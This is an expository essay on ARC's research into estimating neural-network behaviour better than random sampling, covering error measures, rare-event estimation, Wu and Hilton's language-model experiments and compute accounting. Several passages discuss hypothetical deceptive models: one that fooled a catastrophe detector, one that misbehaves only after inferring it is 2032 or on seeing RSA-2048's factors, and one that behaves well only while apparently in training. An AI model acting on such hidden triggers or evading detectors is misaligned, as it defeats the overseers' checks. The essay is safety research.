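A fall in variance also doesn't prove that g came from an analysis of structure. *Interpretable Neural Approximation of Stochastic Reaction Dynamics with Guaranteed Reliability* (2025) uses a trained neural network to reduce the variance of Monte Carlo estimates for random reaction systems while keeping the estimates' guarantees. It notes that an analytic approximation could replace the trained network. Either would give the same kind of benefit.

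In other hybrids, sampling and deduction are harder to separate. Hilton describes a method called quadratic logit decomposition, which runs a language model on many inputs and splits each resulting vector in the final hidden layer into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part. A thousand runs give a million combinations, which may include an event too rare to occur in the runs. A sorting algorithm avoids checking the combinations one by one. The method learns the distribution of each part by induction, then presumes that the two parts are independent.

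Hilton classes this method as white-box, meaning it uses the model's internals, but calls the split between white-box and black-box "a little bit arbitrary". His black-box methods use gradients, which also depend on the internals. When a listener asked what made the method white-box, he said he hoped for methods that would make much more use of the intermediate layers. The label matters here because beating sampling would suggest that the independence assumption is good enough at the last layer, but would not explain how the earlier layers produced the vectors there.

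One could also train a second network to predict the average from the first network's weights. It would draw no samples when making an estimate, so it would satisfy the rule. But its predictions would generalise from the networks in its training set, much as sampling generalises from inputs, and the averages it was trained on would usually come from sampling. ARC allows any method in its public estimation contest, so such a predictor would be eligible.

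When one neural network is trained to estimate properties of others, whether its estimates count as explanations matters most for networks unlike those in its training set, such as one with a hidden mechanism that they lacked. If the predictor had only learned a statistical pattern, we would have no reason to expect it to be right about such a network. Training might instead have produced something equivalent to covariance propagation, in which case the predictor would be making deductions that nobody had checked. Finding out which it had learned would require an explanation of the predictor.

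### Usefulness and understanding

Someone who only needs an estimate should use whichever method has the lowest error for the available compute, whether or not it is mechanistic. ARC runs its contest on this basis, although it strongly expects the best algorithm to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

A small error is not enough to show understanding, even when the estimate is clearly mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of guessing, before any analysis, that a model choosing between 10 numbers is right 10% of the time. This guess is a deduction, takes no compute and would be about right for an untrained network. It is off by 85 percentage points for one trained network with 432 parameters, which picks one of 10 positions with 95.3% accuracy.

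An estimate for one network can be close by luck, so ARC recommends averaging the squared error over many versions of the network. One can train these versions from different random seeds or, with less compute, add noise to the weights. Averaging rules out a lucky guess, but a second network trained as a predictor might still do well. One has to examine how an estimator works to tell whether it is reliable for a structural reason, because its errors alone are not enough to determine this.

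Researchers can also understand part of a network without having a good estimate of its accuracy. In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons compute. Some track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. Other researchers would reasonably call this progress, but ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it hasn't led to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

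The distinction matters in practice when an explanation has to do more than produce an average. ARC wants to explain why a detector of catastrophes normally outputs 0, and then to flag any input on which it outputs 0 for an unusual reason, such as the model having fooled the detector. Sampling can measure how often the detector outputs 0 but cannot distinguish the reasons, so a sampler could not replace a mechanistic estimator here even if the two had the same error.

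### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language and read by an algorithm. It might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks, and concedes that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

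One objection is that judging explanations this way abandons the purpose of interpretability. People look inside networks partly to notice things they hadn't thought to ask about, and an estimator returns only the average of a quantity someone has already specified. If nobody has specified a certain kind of harm, nobody will notice it from a list of a billion coefficients, but they might from a readable description. People would also have to trust an explanation they couldn't check themselves. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* raises this concern, and its author is "not fully on-board" with ARC's redefinition.

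The same explainer makes a good case for the change. A numerical test doesn't depend on a person's skill at recognising patterns in a network, and it gives a computer something to optimise, so the search for explanations could be automated. Interpretability has long been confined to small systems and simple tasks, partly because it lacked such a measure.

The objection is right that losing readability is a real loss, but comparing explanations with sampling doesn't itself require giving it up. Readable explanations can pass the test, such as the remark that x2 occurs in both clauses of the small circuit. Readability has to be given up only if large networks have no complete explanation that people can follow. ARC believes they have none, and if it is right, insisting on readability means settling for a partial explanation. A partial explanation might still be better for noticing unforeseen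 problems.

### Surprise accounting, proofs and faithfulness

In surprise accounting, even a partial explanation can lower the total. The Alignment Research Center's total for the circuit with 8 inputs that always outputs TRUE fell from 256 bits to 23 in three steps. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND, and leaves each of the 256 outputs with log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise, for a total of 107.25 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and raises the probability of TRUE only from 3/4 to about 0.78, so the total barely falls, to 107.17 bits. Describing how the AND and OR gates match up takes another 7 bits, and together these facts make the output certain, so only the 23 bits of explanation remain.

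Noticing the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise, but the resulting estimate is less accurate than a single random run, which is exact for this circuit. Exhaustive checking, by contrast, gives the exact answer by running all 256 inputs, without generalising. It matches sampling once there is time for 256 runs, but it gets no credit under surprise accounting because it leaves all 256 bits unexplained.

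By the same reasoning, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. ARC has also counted the bits for some very small trained networks. It generally considers it harder to fully understand a network by this standard than to match sampling.

Unlike sampling or a mechanistic estimate, a compact proof provides a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which ARC supported, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but the longest proof. The shortest proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure achieve tighter bounds for their length.

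ARC doubts that proofs can work for large networks, because a proof must allow for every way the parts might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound, and together these bounds loosen the result. ARC's own explanation of the same transformer approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. Unlike a valid proof, however, the estimate can be overturned if new structure is discovered.

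Suppose a network is right on 98% of inputs and someone proves that it is right on at least 60%. If we estimate its accuracy as 80%, the midpoint of the remaining range, the squared error is 0.0324. Estimating from one random run has an expected squared error of 0.0196, so a sound proof can give a worse estimate than a single sample. Conversely, if a network outputs one bit of a cryptographic hash of its input, treating the bit as random immediately gives an estimated average of 1/2. This estimate is probably closer to the true average than any feasible sample would be, but its accuracy seems too hard to prove.

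Some explanations pick out the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Researchers typically score the faithfulness of these explanations by disabling the other parts, running the network on a sample of inputs and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The score is therefore a sampled average, and it can miss parts that matter only on rare inputs. Hilton describes a dangerous model that behaves normally until it infers that the year is 2032. An explanation that left out this check could still score perfectly on every sampled input.

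A high faithfulness score doesn't provide an estimate of a network's average output. Suppose 10 of a network's 100 parts reproduce 99% of its answers on a sample. The explanation is faithful by this measure, but to estimate the average, someone would still have to run the 10 parts on random inputs, which is sampling from a smaller network. Conversely, covariance propagation can accurately estimate the average output of a wide random MLP from the covariances of whole layers, but it doesn't identify a small set of neurons to keep while disabling the rest, so it can't be given a faithfulness score.

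## Choosing the quantity, the inputs and the error measure

A mechanistic estimate can beat sampling on one average property of a network and lose on another. Whoever sets up the comparison has to specify the quantity, the inputs and the measure of error, and a bad choice can let a worthless estimate beat sampling. For example, an untrained network that chooses between 10 numbers has an accuracy of about 10%, which can be guessed without analyzing the network. Its expected loss also depends on how far apart its scores for the 10 numbers tend to be, and estimating that takes some analysis of the layers.

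### What to average

Mean output is the easiest quantity to deduce. In many networks the last step is a weighted sum, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so an estimator needs only the average of each neuron in the last hidden layer. Wu and colleagues estimate the mean output of random MLPs, but people seldom want to know it for a trained network. We can learn little about what a language model writes from the average score it gives to the word "tree".

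Expected loss is more interesting because it is what training reduces. But a loss compares the output with a right answer, so the function to average has to include a rule that supplies the right answer. A short program can do this when the task is to find the second-largest number in a list, but when the task is to name the animal in a photograph, the answers come from people and there is no rule to analyse.

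Accuracy and the frequency of an output are harder to deduce because they depend on how often one score exceeds all the others, which depends on the whole shape of the distribution of scores. Hilton reports that when his team modelled a language model's final scores as Gaussian, the fit was poor in the tails, where rare outputs come from.

Measuring loss instead of accuracy doesn't avoid the problem of rare mistakes. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.01 on the 99% of inputs that it gets right and a loss of 5 on the rest. After 1,000 random runs, the estimate of the error rate is typically off by about 31% of its true value, and the estimate of the expected loss by about 26%, because both depend on the same ten or so mistakes.

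The quantity also has to be defined exactly, which is difficult for the behaviour people worry about most. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining a vague event such as "the model writes buggy code" by giving the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains a bug, and counting the event as having happened if GPT-4 ends its reply with "yes". GPT-4 then becomes part of the function that needs explaining, and its mistakes become part of the definition. If the model samples its words at random, the random bits can count as part of the input.

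### Where the inputs come from

The simplest input distributions have a formula. ARC uses uniformly random bits in its general statement and Gaussian inputs for MLPs, while Wu and Hilton drew every token independently from a fixed list of probabilities. A deduction can start from the formula. If the inputs are independent Gaussians, their means and covariances are known exactly, and the estimator only has to work out what each layer does to them. But such inputs rarely resemble those a network receives in use. Wu and Hilton's English distribution, for example, produces English words and punctuation in random order.

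More realistic inputs can come from a generative model, a network that turns random noise into something like an image. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, one network turns noise into a picture of an animal and a classifier then labels the picture. Together they form one larger network whose input is noise, so the formal statement applies unchanged. But each run now also requires compute for the generator, and the explanation has to cover both networks. The resulting average is also taken over generated pictures of animals rather than real photographs.

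Most inputs of practical interest, such as web pages or the prompts that users type, are known only through examples. Treating those examples as the whole distribution leaves nothing to estimate, because running the network once on each gives the exact average. If the aim is the average over the process that produced the examples, even checking an estimate is difficult. For instance, a network that is right on 90% of 10,000 test images has a true accuracy that typically differs from the measured one by 0.3 percentage points, so no comparison on those images can show that an estimator is more accurate than that.

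The deeper difficulty is that a deduction has no premises to start from. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC until January 2025, argues that ARC's project is most likely to fail on this point. Matolcsi calls a fact an "empirical regularity" if a network has learned it from data and it has no further explanation inside the network. For example, "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in text because of events in American politics, and no analysis of a language model's weights could derive this. An estimator has to take such facts as given, but there must be a limit to what it may assume. If it may also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it has explained nothing that matters for safety.

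A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the line between facts that need explaining and facts that can be taken as given is now much clearer. ARC no longer takes any fact about a purely computational system as given, such as how much less often a chess program wins against a given opponent after losing its queen. It makes an exception only for facts about an unknown input distribution, where it plans to learn the simplest facts about the data from which the network's performance follows. The researcher argues that this rules out the dangerous case of taking "the model always behaves well" as given, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself.

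So far this is only a plan, and ARC has put it off until it can explain networks whose environment is fully specified. Using a generator instead of real data doesn't solve the problem either. A commenter in the discussion of Matolcsi's post pointed out that the generator has to be trained on real data, so the same unexplained facts reappear in its weights. For now, anyone running the comparison has to use inputs from a formula or define the inputs as whatever a generator produces.

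### Averaging over networks

Lucky estimates on a single network are common enough to matter. If an estimator's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 8% of them are less than a tenth of the typical size, so the squared error on those networks is at least a hundred times smaller than usual. ARC addresses this by averaging over many networks, which requires deciding which networks to include.

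Networks trained from different random seeds have learned the same task separately, so averaging the error over them measures how well the estimator works on networks trained that way. Another option is to add noise to a single network's weights. If the noise is very small, the true average and the estimate barely change, so an estimate that was accurate by chance stays accurate. If the noise is large, the network no longer performs its task. Averaging over contexts needs only one network, since each context provides a new quantity to estimate.

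For untrained networks, one can average the error over new random draws of the weights. Wu and colleagues averaged over 5 random seeds in a main comparison at width 256. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average of five squared errors is typically off by about 63%, so five seeds are enough to establish that one method is a hundred times better than another, but not that it is twice as good.

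The result also depends on whether we average over networks before or after dividing the error by the variance. Suppose an estimator has a squared error of 0.1 on each of two networks, whose outputs have variances of 1 and 0.01. Dividing the average error by the average variance gives 0.1/0.505, or about 0.2, so the estimator is about as good as 5 samples. Dividing separately for each network gives 0.1 and 10, which average to about 5, so the estimator is worse than a single sample. ARC's formal condition averages before dividing, so networks or contexts with a large variance dominate the result, and an estimator can meet the condition while doing badly on all the others.

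### How rare events break squared error

Suppose a network gives a certain output with probability p = 10⁻⁶ and there is time for N = 10⁴ runs. The MSE of sampling is p(1 − p)/N, or about 10⁻¹⁰. Someone who answers "zero" without running the network has a squared error of p², or 10⁻¹². By this measure the guess is a hundred times better than sampling, which would need about a million runs to match it. Yet the guess is useless, because it would be the same if the probability were 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻²⁰.

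Sampling is hardly more informative here. In 99% of attempts, the output never appears in the 10,000 runs, so sampling returns zero too. In most of the remaining attempts it appears once, and the estimate is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. That 1% of attempts accounts for almost all of the MSE, since 0.01 × (10⁻⁴)² = 10⁻¹⁰.

The same guess also satisfies the error condition of the matching sampling principle. Its variance-normalised MSE is p²/(p(1 − p)), which is about p, so it matches sampling at every budget up to roughly 1/p runs. For an event with probability 10⁻¹⁸, answering "zero" would match sampling at any feasible budget. So when N is far below 1/p, beating sampling on squared error is not evidence of understanding.

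Measuring the error relative to p, as (q − p)²/p², where q is the estimate, does not change how methods rank on a single event, because it divides every method's error by the same number. An estimate of zero still beats sampling, scoring 1 against 100. Relative error helps only when averaging over events of different probabilities, where it stops the most common events from dominating. It can also penalize overestimates far more heavily than underestimates, although underestimating is the more serious mistake for catastrophes. An underestimate never scores worse than 1, however extreme it is, whereas an estimate ten times too high scores 81.

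The squared difference of logarithms, (ln p − ln q)², treats an estimate ten times too low exactly like one ten times too high, and gives an estimate of zero an infinite error. Wu and Hilton mainly used another measure that depends only on the ratio of p to q, the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

It is zero when q = p and grows much faster for underestimates than for overestimates. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster unsure of p gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the values they consider possible. The squared difference of logarithms lacks this property. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, the chance of the event is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, but an answer of 10⁻⁷, which is fifty times too low, gets the best expected score under the logarithmic measure.

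The table gives the scores of three wrong answers when p = 10⁻⁶, and the best answer for a forecaster who is unsure whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹.

| Error measure | Answer of zero | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Best answer if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10⁻¹² | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Relative squared error | 1 | 0.81 | 81 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Squared difference of logarithms | infinite | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10⁻⁷ |
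| Itakura–Saito loss | infinite | 6.7 | 1.4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

An infinite penalty for estimating zero also gives plain sampling an infinitely bad score whenever the event doesn't occur in the sample. Anyone using the last two measures therefore needs a rule for replacing zeros with a small positive number, and the choice of that number affects the scores.

### Training against a detector of catastrophes

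ARC is interested in such small probabilities because of a scheme for training AI models safely. The scheme uses a catastrophe detector, which could be a group of AI systems that investigate each output at length, so it may be too slow to run on every output once the model is in use. Training searches for an input distribution on which the detector outputs 1 as often as possible, while adjusting the model to make this happen as rarely as possible. Both steps require an estimate of how often the detector outputs 1. If catastrophes are rare, sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, which doesn't show whether a change to the distribution or the model was an improvement.

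An event that never occurs in training can still matter, because people may use a model on far more inputs than they trained or tested it on. If a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per input, testing a million inputs has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but ten billion inputs in use would produce about ten failures. The inputs can also change. An attacker may look for inputs that cause a failure, or the model may behave well only while it seems to be in training.

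The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that make the model fail and then train on them. For Hilton's imagined model that fails only once it is 2032, they would have to forge newspapers convincing enough to pass its checks. An estimator of small probabilities needs only a distribution that includes a convincing newspaper, so developers could randomize details they can't get right, such as the president's name. The estimator would have to determine from the model's internals that a newspaper could pass every check, even if no sampled one does.

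ARC's detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions has this form. ARC suggests using 3 million runs to estimate its probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but the resulting estimate is very inaccurate. With a million runs for each condition, each is expected to occur once and has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. There is a 75% chance that at least one condition never occurs, which makes the product of the three estimated frequencies zero. If every run reveals all three conditions, each is expected to occur three times in 3 million runs. The product is then zero only 14% of the time, but its typical error is still larger than 10⁻¹⁸ itself.

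A useful estimate takes more runs, but still a feasible number. With 100 million runs for each condition, each probability is typically off by 10% and the product by about 17%. Sampling the detector directly would take more than 10¹⁹ runs to be as accurate, about a hundred billion times as many as estimating the probabilities separately and multiplying them.

The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent, which we can't confirm from the runs. Suppose that one input in a billion has an unusual feature that triggers all three conditions together. The probability of each condition rises only from 1.000 in a million to 1.001 in a million, a change too small to detect with 100 million runs. But the probability of a catastrophe rises to 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Only knowledge of the model's structure and of the inputs could rule this out.

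### Rare outputs of small language models

In 2024, before ARC adopted the comparison with sampling as its standard, Wu and Hilton tested several methods on small but real language models. They presented the results at the ICLR conference in 2025. The models were three transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, which other researchers had trained on web text and computer code. The rare event was a model giving a chosen token the highest score as the next token.

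Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, all with independent tokens. The distributions included random hexadecimal characters, Spanish words, and prompts that set up a pattern of letters and words for the model to continue. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only when the methods were final. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs for each distribution. They usually picked 256 tokens at random from those with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs per distribution or token.

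The values treated as true are uncertain for the least likely tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about 4 times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency is typically off by almost half. This error is small compared with the errors in the methods' estimates, which were often off by a factor of five or more.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an output occurs only when the first token is one with a probability of 1/10,000, one can draw that token half the time and count each occurrence as 1/5,000. One method used gradients to raise the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's score, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high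 target score, so it could find tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations without looking for an input that produces the event. The simpler one fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each final hidden vector into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. If both parts contribute equally to a rare output with probability 10⁻⁹, about 30,000 runs should be enough to detect it. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, it takes around 100,000, and if only one part contributes, it takes a billion, the same as plain sampling.

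Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton transformed each estimate x into axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the Itakura–Saito loss. They fitted a, b and c on all the tokens but one and tested them on the one left out. Testing this way prevents overfitting, but the fitting requires the true probabilities of many similar events, which nobody would have for real catastrophes. The scores measure how well a method's output tracks the true probability after calibration, and they may overstate the accuracy of the raw estimates.

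| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

These are average Itakura–Saito losses over the eight distributions (lower is better). Importance sampling did best, quadratic logit decomposition came next, and the Gaussian fit barely improved on a constant. Scoring by the squared difference of logarithms gave qualitatively the same result and is easier to interpret. For the 4-layer model, even the best method, the random walk, was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 9 for quadratic logit decomposition and 14 for the constant guess.

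Results varied widely between distributions, which the averages do not show. On the letter-pattern prompts, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 with the 4-layer model, while every other method scored above 2.1. On Spanish words, quadratic logit decomposition beat the random walk for all three models. It also had a handicap that the table does not show, because it can use the same runs for all 256 tokens, as plain sampling can. Importance sampling needs new runs for each token, or about 17 million in total. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce a token of probability 10⁻⁵ about 170 times. The ranking therefore applies to estimating the probability of one particular token, and might change if the goal is to estimate all 256.

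Wu and Hilton also ran quadratic logit decomposition with many more samples. Its loss fell, then levelled off above that of importance sampling. More samples would remove the error from an uneven split, so the remaining error must come from treating the two parts as independent when they are not. This is the same kind of failure as missing the shared input in a circuit.

They remained interested in extrapolation for two reasons. First, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which is infeasible for some models, such as one that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Second, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is in effect adversarial training, whereas training it to lower an estimate deduced from activations would be a new technique. Neither reason changes the result of the experiment. The experiment covers only single tokens and inputs without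 grammar, while the outputs that worry people are long texts or sequences of actions.

ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. Wu and colleagues later found that on random MLPs, their approach's advantage over plain sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. But Hilton said in October 2025 that ARC had not shown that its principle holds for realistic transformers.

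### Objections to estimating small probabilities

Matolcsi, whom Wu and Hilton thank for theoretical contributions, regards their experiment as a negative result for ARC's approach. ARC recommends his criticism to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. He mainly doubts whether anyone can estimate small probabilities for realistic questions at all. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A story could reach that ending in a vast number of ways, and Matolcsi doesn't see how to add them all up. The detector with three conditions is easy by comparison, because it needs only one multiplication. Even if the matching sampling principle is true, it doesn't guarantee a useful answer here, because an estimate of zero would satisfy its error condition.

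Matolcsi also doubts that the estimates could be realistic for the prompts people send. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of such a prompt would be 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, and this correlation depends on the people writing the prompts rather than on the model. ARC answers that an estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi finds this a reasonable goal but says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it means for a model to "know" the probability of such an event.

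The estimates could still be useful in training, where developers need only a number to push down. But training against an estimator may produce a model that gets low estimates without being safe. Someone also has to find input distributions on which a failure is likely enough to show up, which may be almost as hard as finding inputs that cause the failure.

The difficulty is greatest for a model that misbehaves only on a signal nobody can produce. Paul Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The model could easily check the factors by multiplying them. If developers put random numbers of the right length into its prompts, the probability of hitting a factor is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. If the model also fails by accident with probability 10⁻¹², even a perfect estimate of its total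 failure probability would be useless for training, because the total would be the same to hundreds of decimal places whether or not the model would misbehave on the signal. Taking logarithms would not help. Wu and Hilton recognise part of this problem and ask for a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident.

ARC's response is to allow distributions that nobody can sample from, such as all prompts that contain the correct factors. The failure would be common on that distribution, and an estimator that works from the model's structure might find it without seeing an example. Hilton makes the same suggestion for inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for doing this. In the discussion of his post, a researcher at ARC said that small estimates being "lost in the noise" was one of the objections that worried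 them most. They later conceded that estimation limited to formally defined inputs and catastrophes was not an especially compelling application, partly because any realistic model will have learned from real data.

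## Setting the sampling baseline and counting compute

To compare mechanistic estimates and samplers on one scale, Wu and colleagues use variance-normalised MSE. This is the MSE divided by σ², the variance of a single forward pass, so the average of N random runs scores exactly 1/N. An estimate that scores s is therefore as accurate as 1/s random samples. We can call this number its equivalent samples, which was 28 for the naive deduction for the small circuit.

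### From error to equivalent samples

Suppose an estimate takes as much compute as 300 forward passes and has a variance-normalised MSE of 10⁻⁵. Sampling would need 100,000 samples to match that error, which is about 333 times as much compute. With the compute of 300 passes, sampling would have a variance-normalised MSE of 1/300, about 333 times the estimate's. The two ratios agree because sampling's MSE is inversely proportional to its compute.

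The gain of 333 applies only at this budget. With a million runs, sampling would be ten times as accurate as the estimate, unless the estimator has a more accurate setting that uses more compute. With the right weights, averaging an estimate as accurate as 100,000 samples with the result of 50,000 actual runs also gives the accuracy of 150,000 samples, because sampling errors average to zero whatever error the deduction makes.

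The conversion requires σ², which published results don't always include. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, a guide from the platform that hosts ARC's contest, lists the errors of some simple estimators on random MLPs with 8 layers of width 256. One of them, mean propagation, carries only a mean and a variance for each neuron from layer to layer. Its MSE is 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, which the guide describes as about 1,000 times better than the MSE of 0.83 from always answering zero. But these networks have an average squared output of about 1, so the variance of one run is only about 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. Dividing by this variance gives mean propagation a normalised MSE of about 0.0044, which sampling would match with about 230 samples.

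Mean propagation takes 2.7 million FLOPs, or about 2.6 forward passes, so its gain over sampling is about 90. Covariance propagation has an MSE of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the same networks, which sampling needs about 4,600 samples to match. It takes 404 million FLOPs, or 385 passes, so its gain is only 12. Covariance propagation is still the better choice when 385 passes are available, because mean propagation can't use the extra compute to become more accurate.

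### When the true value has no formula

We need the true average to measure an estimator's error, but for most networks no formula gives it. The usual substitute is the average from a very long sampling run. Wu and colleagues ran each network on 2³⁴ random inputs, about 17 billion, and treated the average as the true value. They used the same runs to estimate σ².

This reference value has its own sampling error, with a normalised MSE of 1/2³⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. On average, this error adds to the measured squared error of the estimator under test. A perfect estimate would therefore appear to have an error of 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and an estimate that really had this error would appear to have twice as much. If the true error is a hundred times this floor, the distortion is only 1%. One can subtract the expected floor from the measurements, but the reference's actual error varies randomly from network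 to network, so an estimator error far below the floor can't be distinguished from that variation.

For a network with 4 hidden layers of width 256, the reference run takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. This doesn't count toward either competitor's compute, because the run is used only to judge them. Lowering the error floor tenfold would take ten times as many forward passes. The AIcrowd contest uses only a billion, for a floor of 10⁻⁹. That is low enough for its 8-layer networks, because each estimate has a budget of 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, or about 65,000 forward passes. Plain sampling with that whole budget would have an error about 15,000 times the floor.

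Networks with a single hidden layer provide a check on the procedure because their average output has an exact formula. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and a neuron outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, its average output is the length of its weight vector divided by √(2π). The network's average output is a weighted sum of these averages. Wu and colleagues' estimators are exact in this case, so any difference from the reference value should be sampling error.

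The reference run also limits what the comparison can establish about large networks. Suppose a network takes so much compute to run that the reference run can include at most a million samples. The floor is then 10⁻⁶, and we can't distinguish an estimate as accurate as a billion samples from one as accurate as ten million. So we can confirm a win over sampling only at accuracies that sampling can reach. Beyond that, we have to rely on a proof or on a trend from smaller networks.

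### Asymptotic time, FLOPs and wall-clock time

An estimator's gain over sampling depends on how we count compute. Asymptotic time describes how compute grows with the size of the problem and ignores constant factors. To reach a squared error of about ε² on random MLPs of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. The algorithm is therefore asymptotically faster by a factor of n, but because of the ignored constants, it may not be 256 times faster at width 256.

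The paper's compute formulas show how much constants can matter. The algorithms track cumulants, which include means, covariances and higher-order statistics that measure departures from a Gaussian. Storing the third-order cumulants in compressed form should reduce compute by a factor of n, the layer width, but the formulas give a factor of only about 5 for a network with 4 hidden layers of width 256. In one version that tracks fourth-order cumulants, the compute per layer is 1.25n⁵ + 3,083n⁴ plus smaller terms. Asymptotic analysis keeps only the n⁵ term, although the n⁴ term is larger at widths below about 2,470.

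Counting FLOPs includes constant factors without making the result depend on how well someone has tuned the code. ARC chose a FLOP count for the contest to reduce the advantage of heavily optimised numerical routines. But conventions for counting FLOPs differ. A simple sampler in AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* estimates its own compute by counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, whereas Wu and colleagues count them as two. Either convention is fine if both competitors use it, but mixing them changes the gain by a factor of two.

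Wu and colleagues also had to decide which operations to count:

**Matrix multiplication.** The paper assumes that matrices are multiplied by the ordinary method, which takes about 2n³ FLOPs for two n-by-n matrices. Strassen's method splits each matrix into blocks and does 7 block multiplications instead of 8. Applied five levels deep, it removes almost half of the multiplications but needs more additions. Both the estimator and the sampler could use it, because a sampler that runs many inputs at once also multiplies large matrices. It would help the sampler more if the estimator spends much of its compute on entry-by-entry arithmetic, which Strassen's method doesn't speed up. The paper is inconsistent about whether the estimator does. The main text says that almost all the FLOPs are typically in matrix multiplications and similar operations, but the appendix on counting says that a large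 portion of the estimator's FLOPs are entry-by-entry. Assuming the ordinary method therefore either favours the estimator or is roughly neutral.

Tables of covariances and higher-order cumulants are symmetric. For example, the covariance of neurons 3 and 7 is also the covariance of neurons 7 and 3. The code computes both, but Wu and colleagues count the work only once. For the main multiplications at large width, they count 3/4 of the FLOPs for covariances, 7/18 for third-order cumulants and 5/32 for fourth-order ones. This favours the estimator by up to a factor of 6.4, since plain sampling has no such duplicates. The discount is reasonable for measuring what the algorithm needs, because specialised code could avoid the duplicates. But they did not write that code, so their count is lower than the number of FLOPs their existing code uses.

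Wu and colleagues used PyTorch, whose standard compute counter ignores additions and multiplications done entry by entry, outside matrix products. They added these operations, which mostly increases the count for their own method.

Wu and colleagues' algorithms compare much less favourably with sampling in wall-clock time than in FLOPs. On B200 GPUs, they still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but their advantage is generally smaller, and in many settings they lose. They spend most of their time on a small fraction of the FLOPs, which run in slow Python code, and they also do duplicate work that the FLOP count leaves out. A sampler spends nearly all its time on large matrix products, which GPUs do quickly. Wu and colleagues expect better code to bring the two measures closer together, especially for wide networks. That is plausible, but for now sampling is often faster.

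The contest combines the two measures. It counts FLOPs, then adds any time that the program spends outside the counted operations, converted at 10¹¹ FLOPs per second. Otherwise, contestants could avoid the budget by doing work outside those operations. But the added time also includes the overhead of calling the counted operations. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*, the pseudonymous contestant skibidi toilet (2026) measured an overhead of about 11 microseconds for each of 10,402 calls. Together, these overheads added the equivalent of 11 billion FLOPs, or 4% of the budget. The contestant also found that accidentally using double-precision numbers doubled the counted compute. ARC warns that a program could cheat the counter outright, for example by changing the counts held in memory.

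None of these measures includes memory. At width 256, a full table of fourth-order cumulants has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 gigabytes in single precision, while a sampler needs to store little more than the weights, the current batch of inputs and a running total. The measures also leave out the work of finding the explanation, which the estimator is given in advance.

### Which sampler to beat

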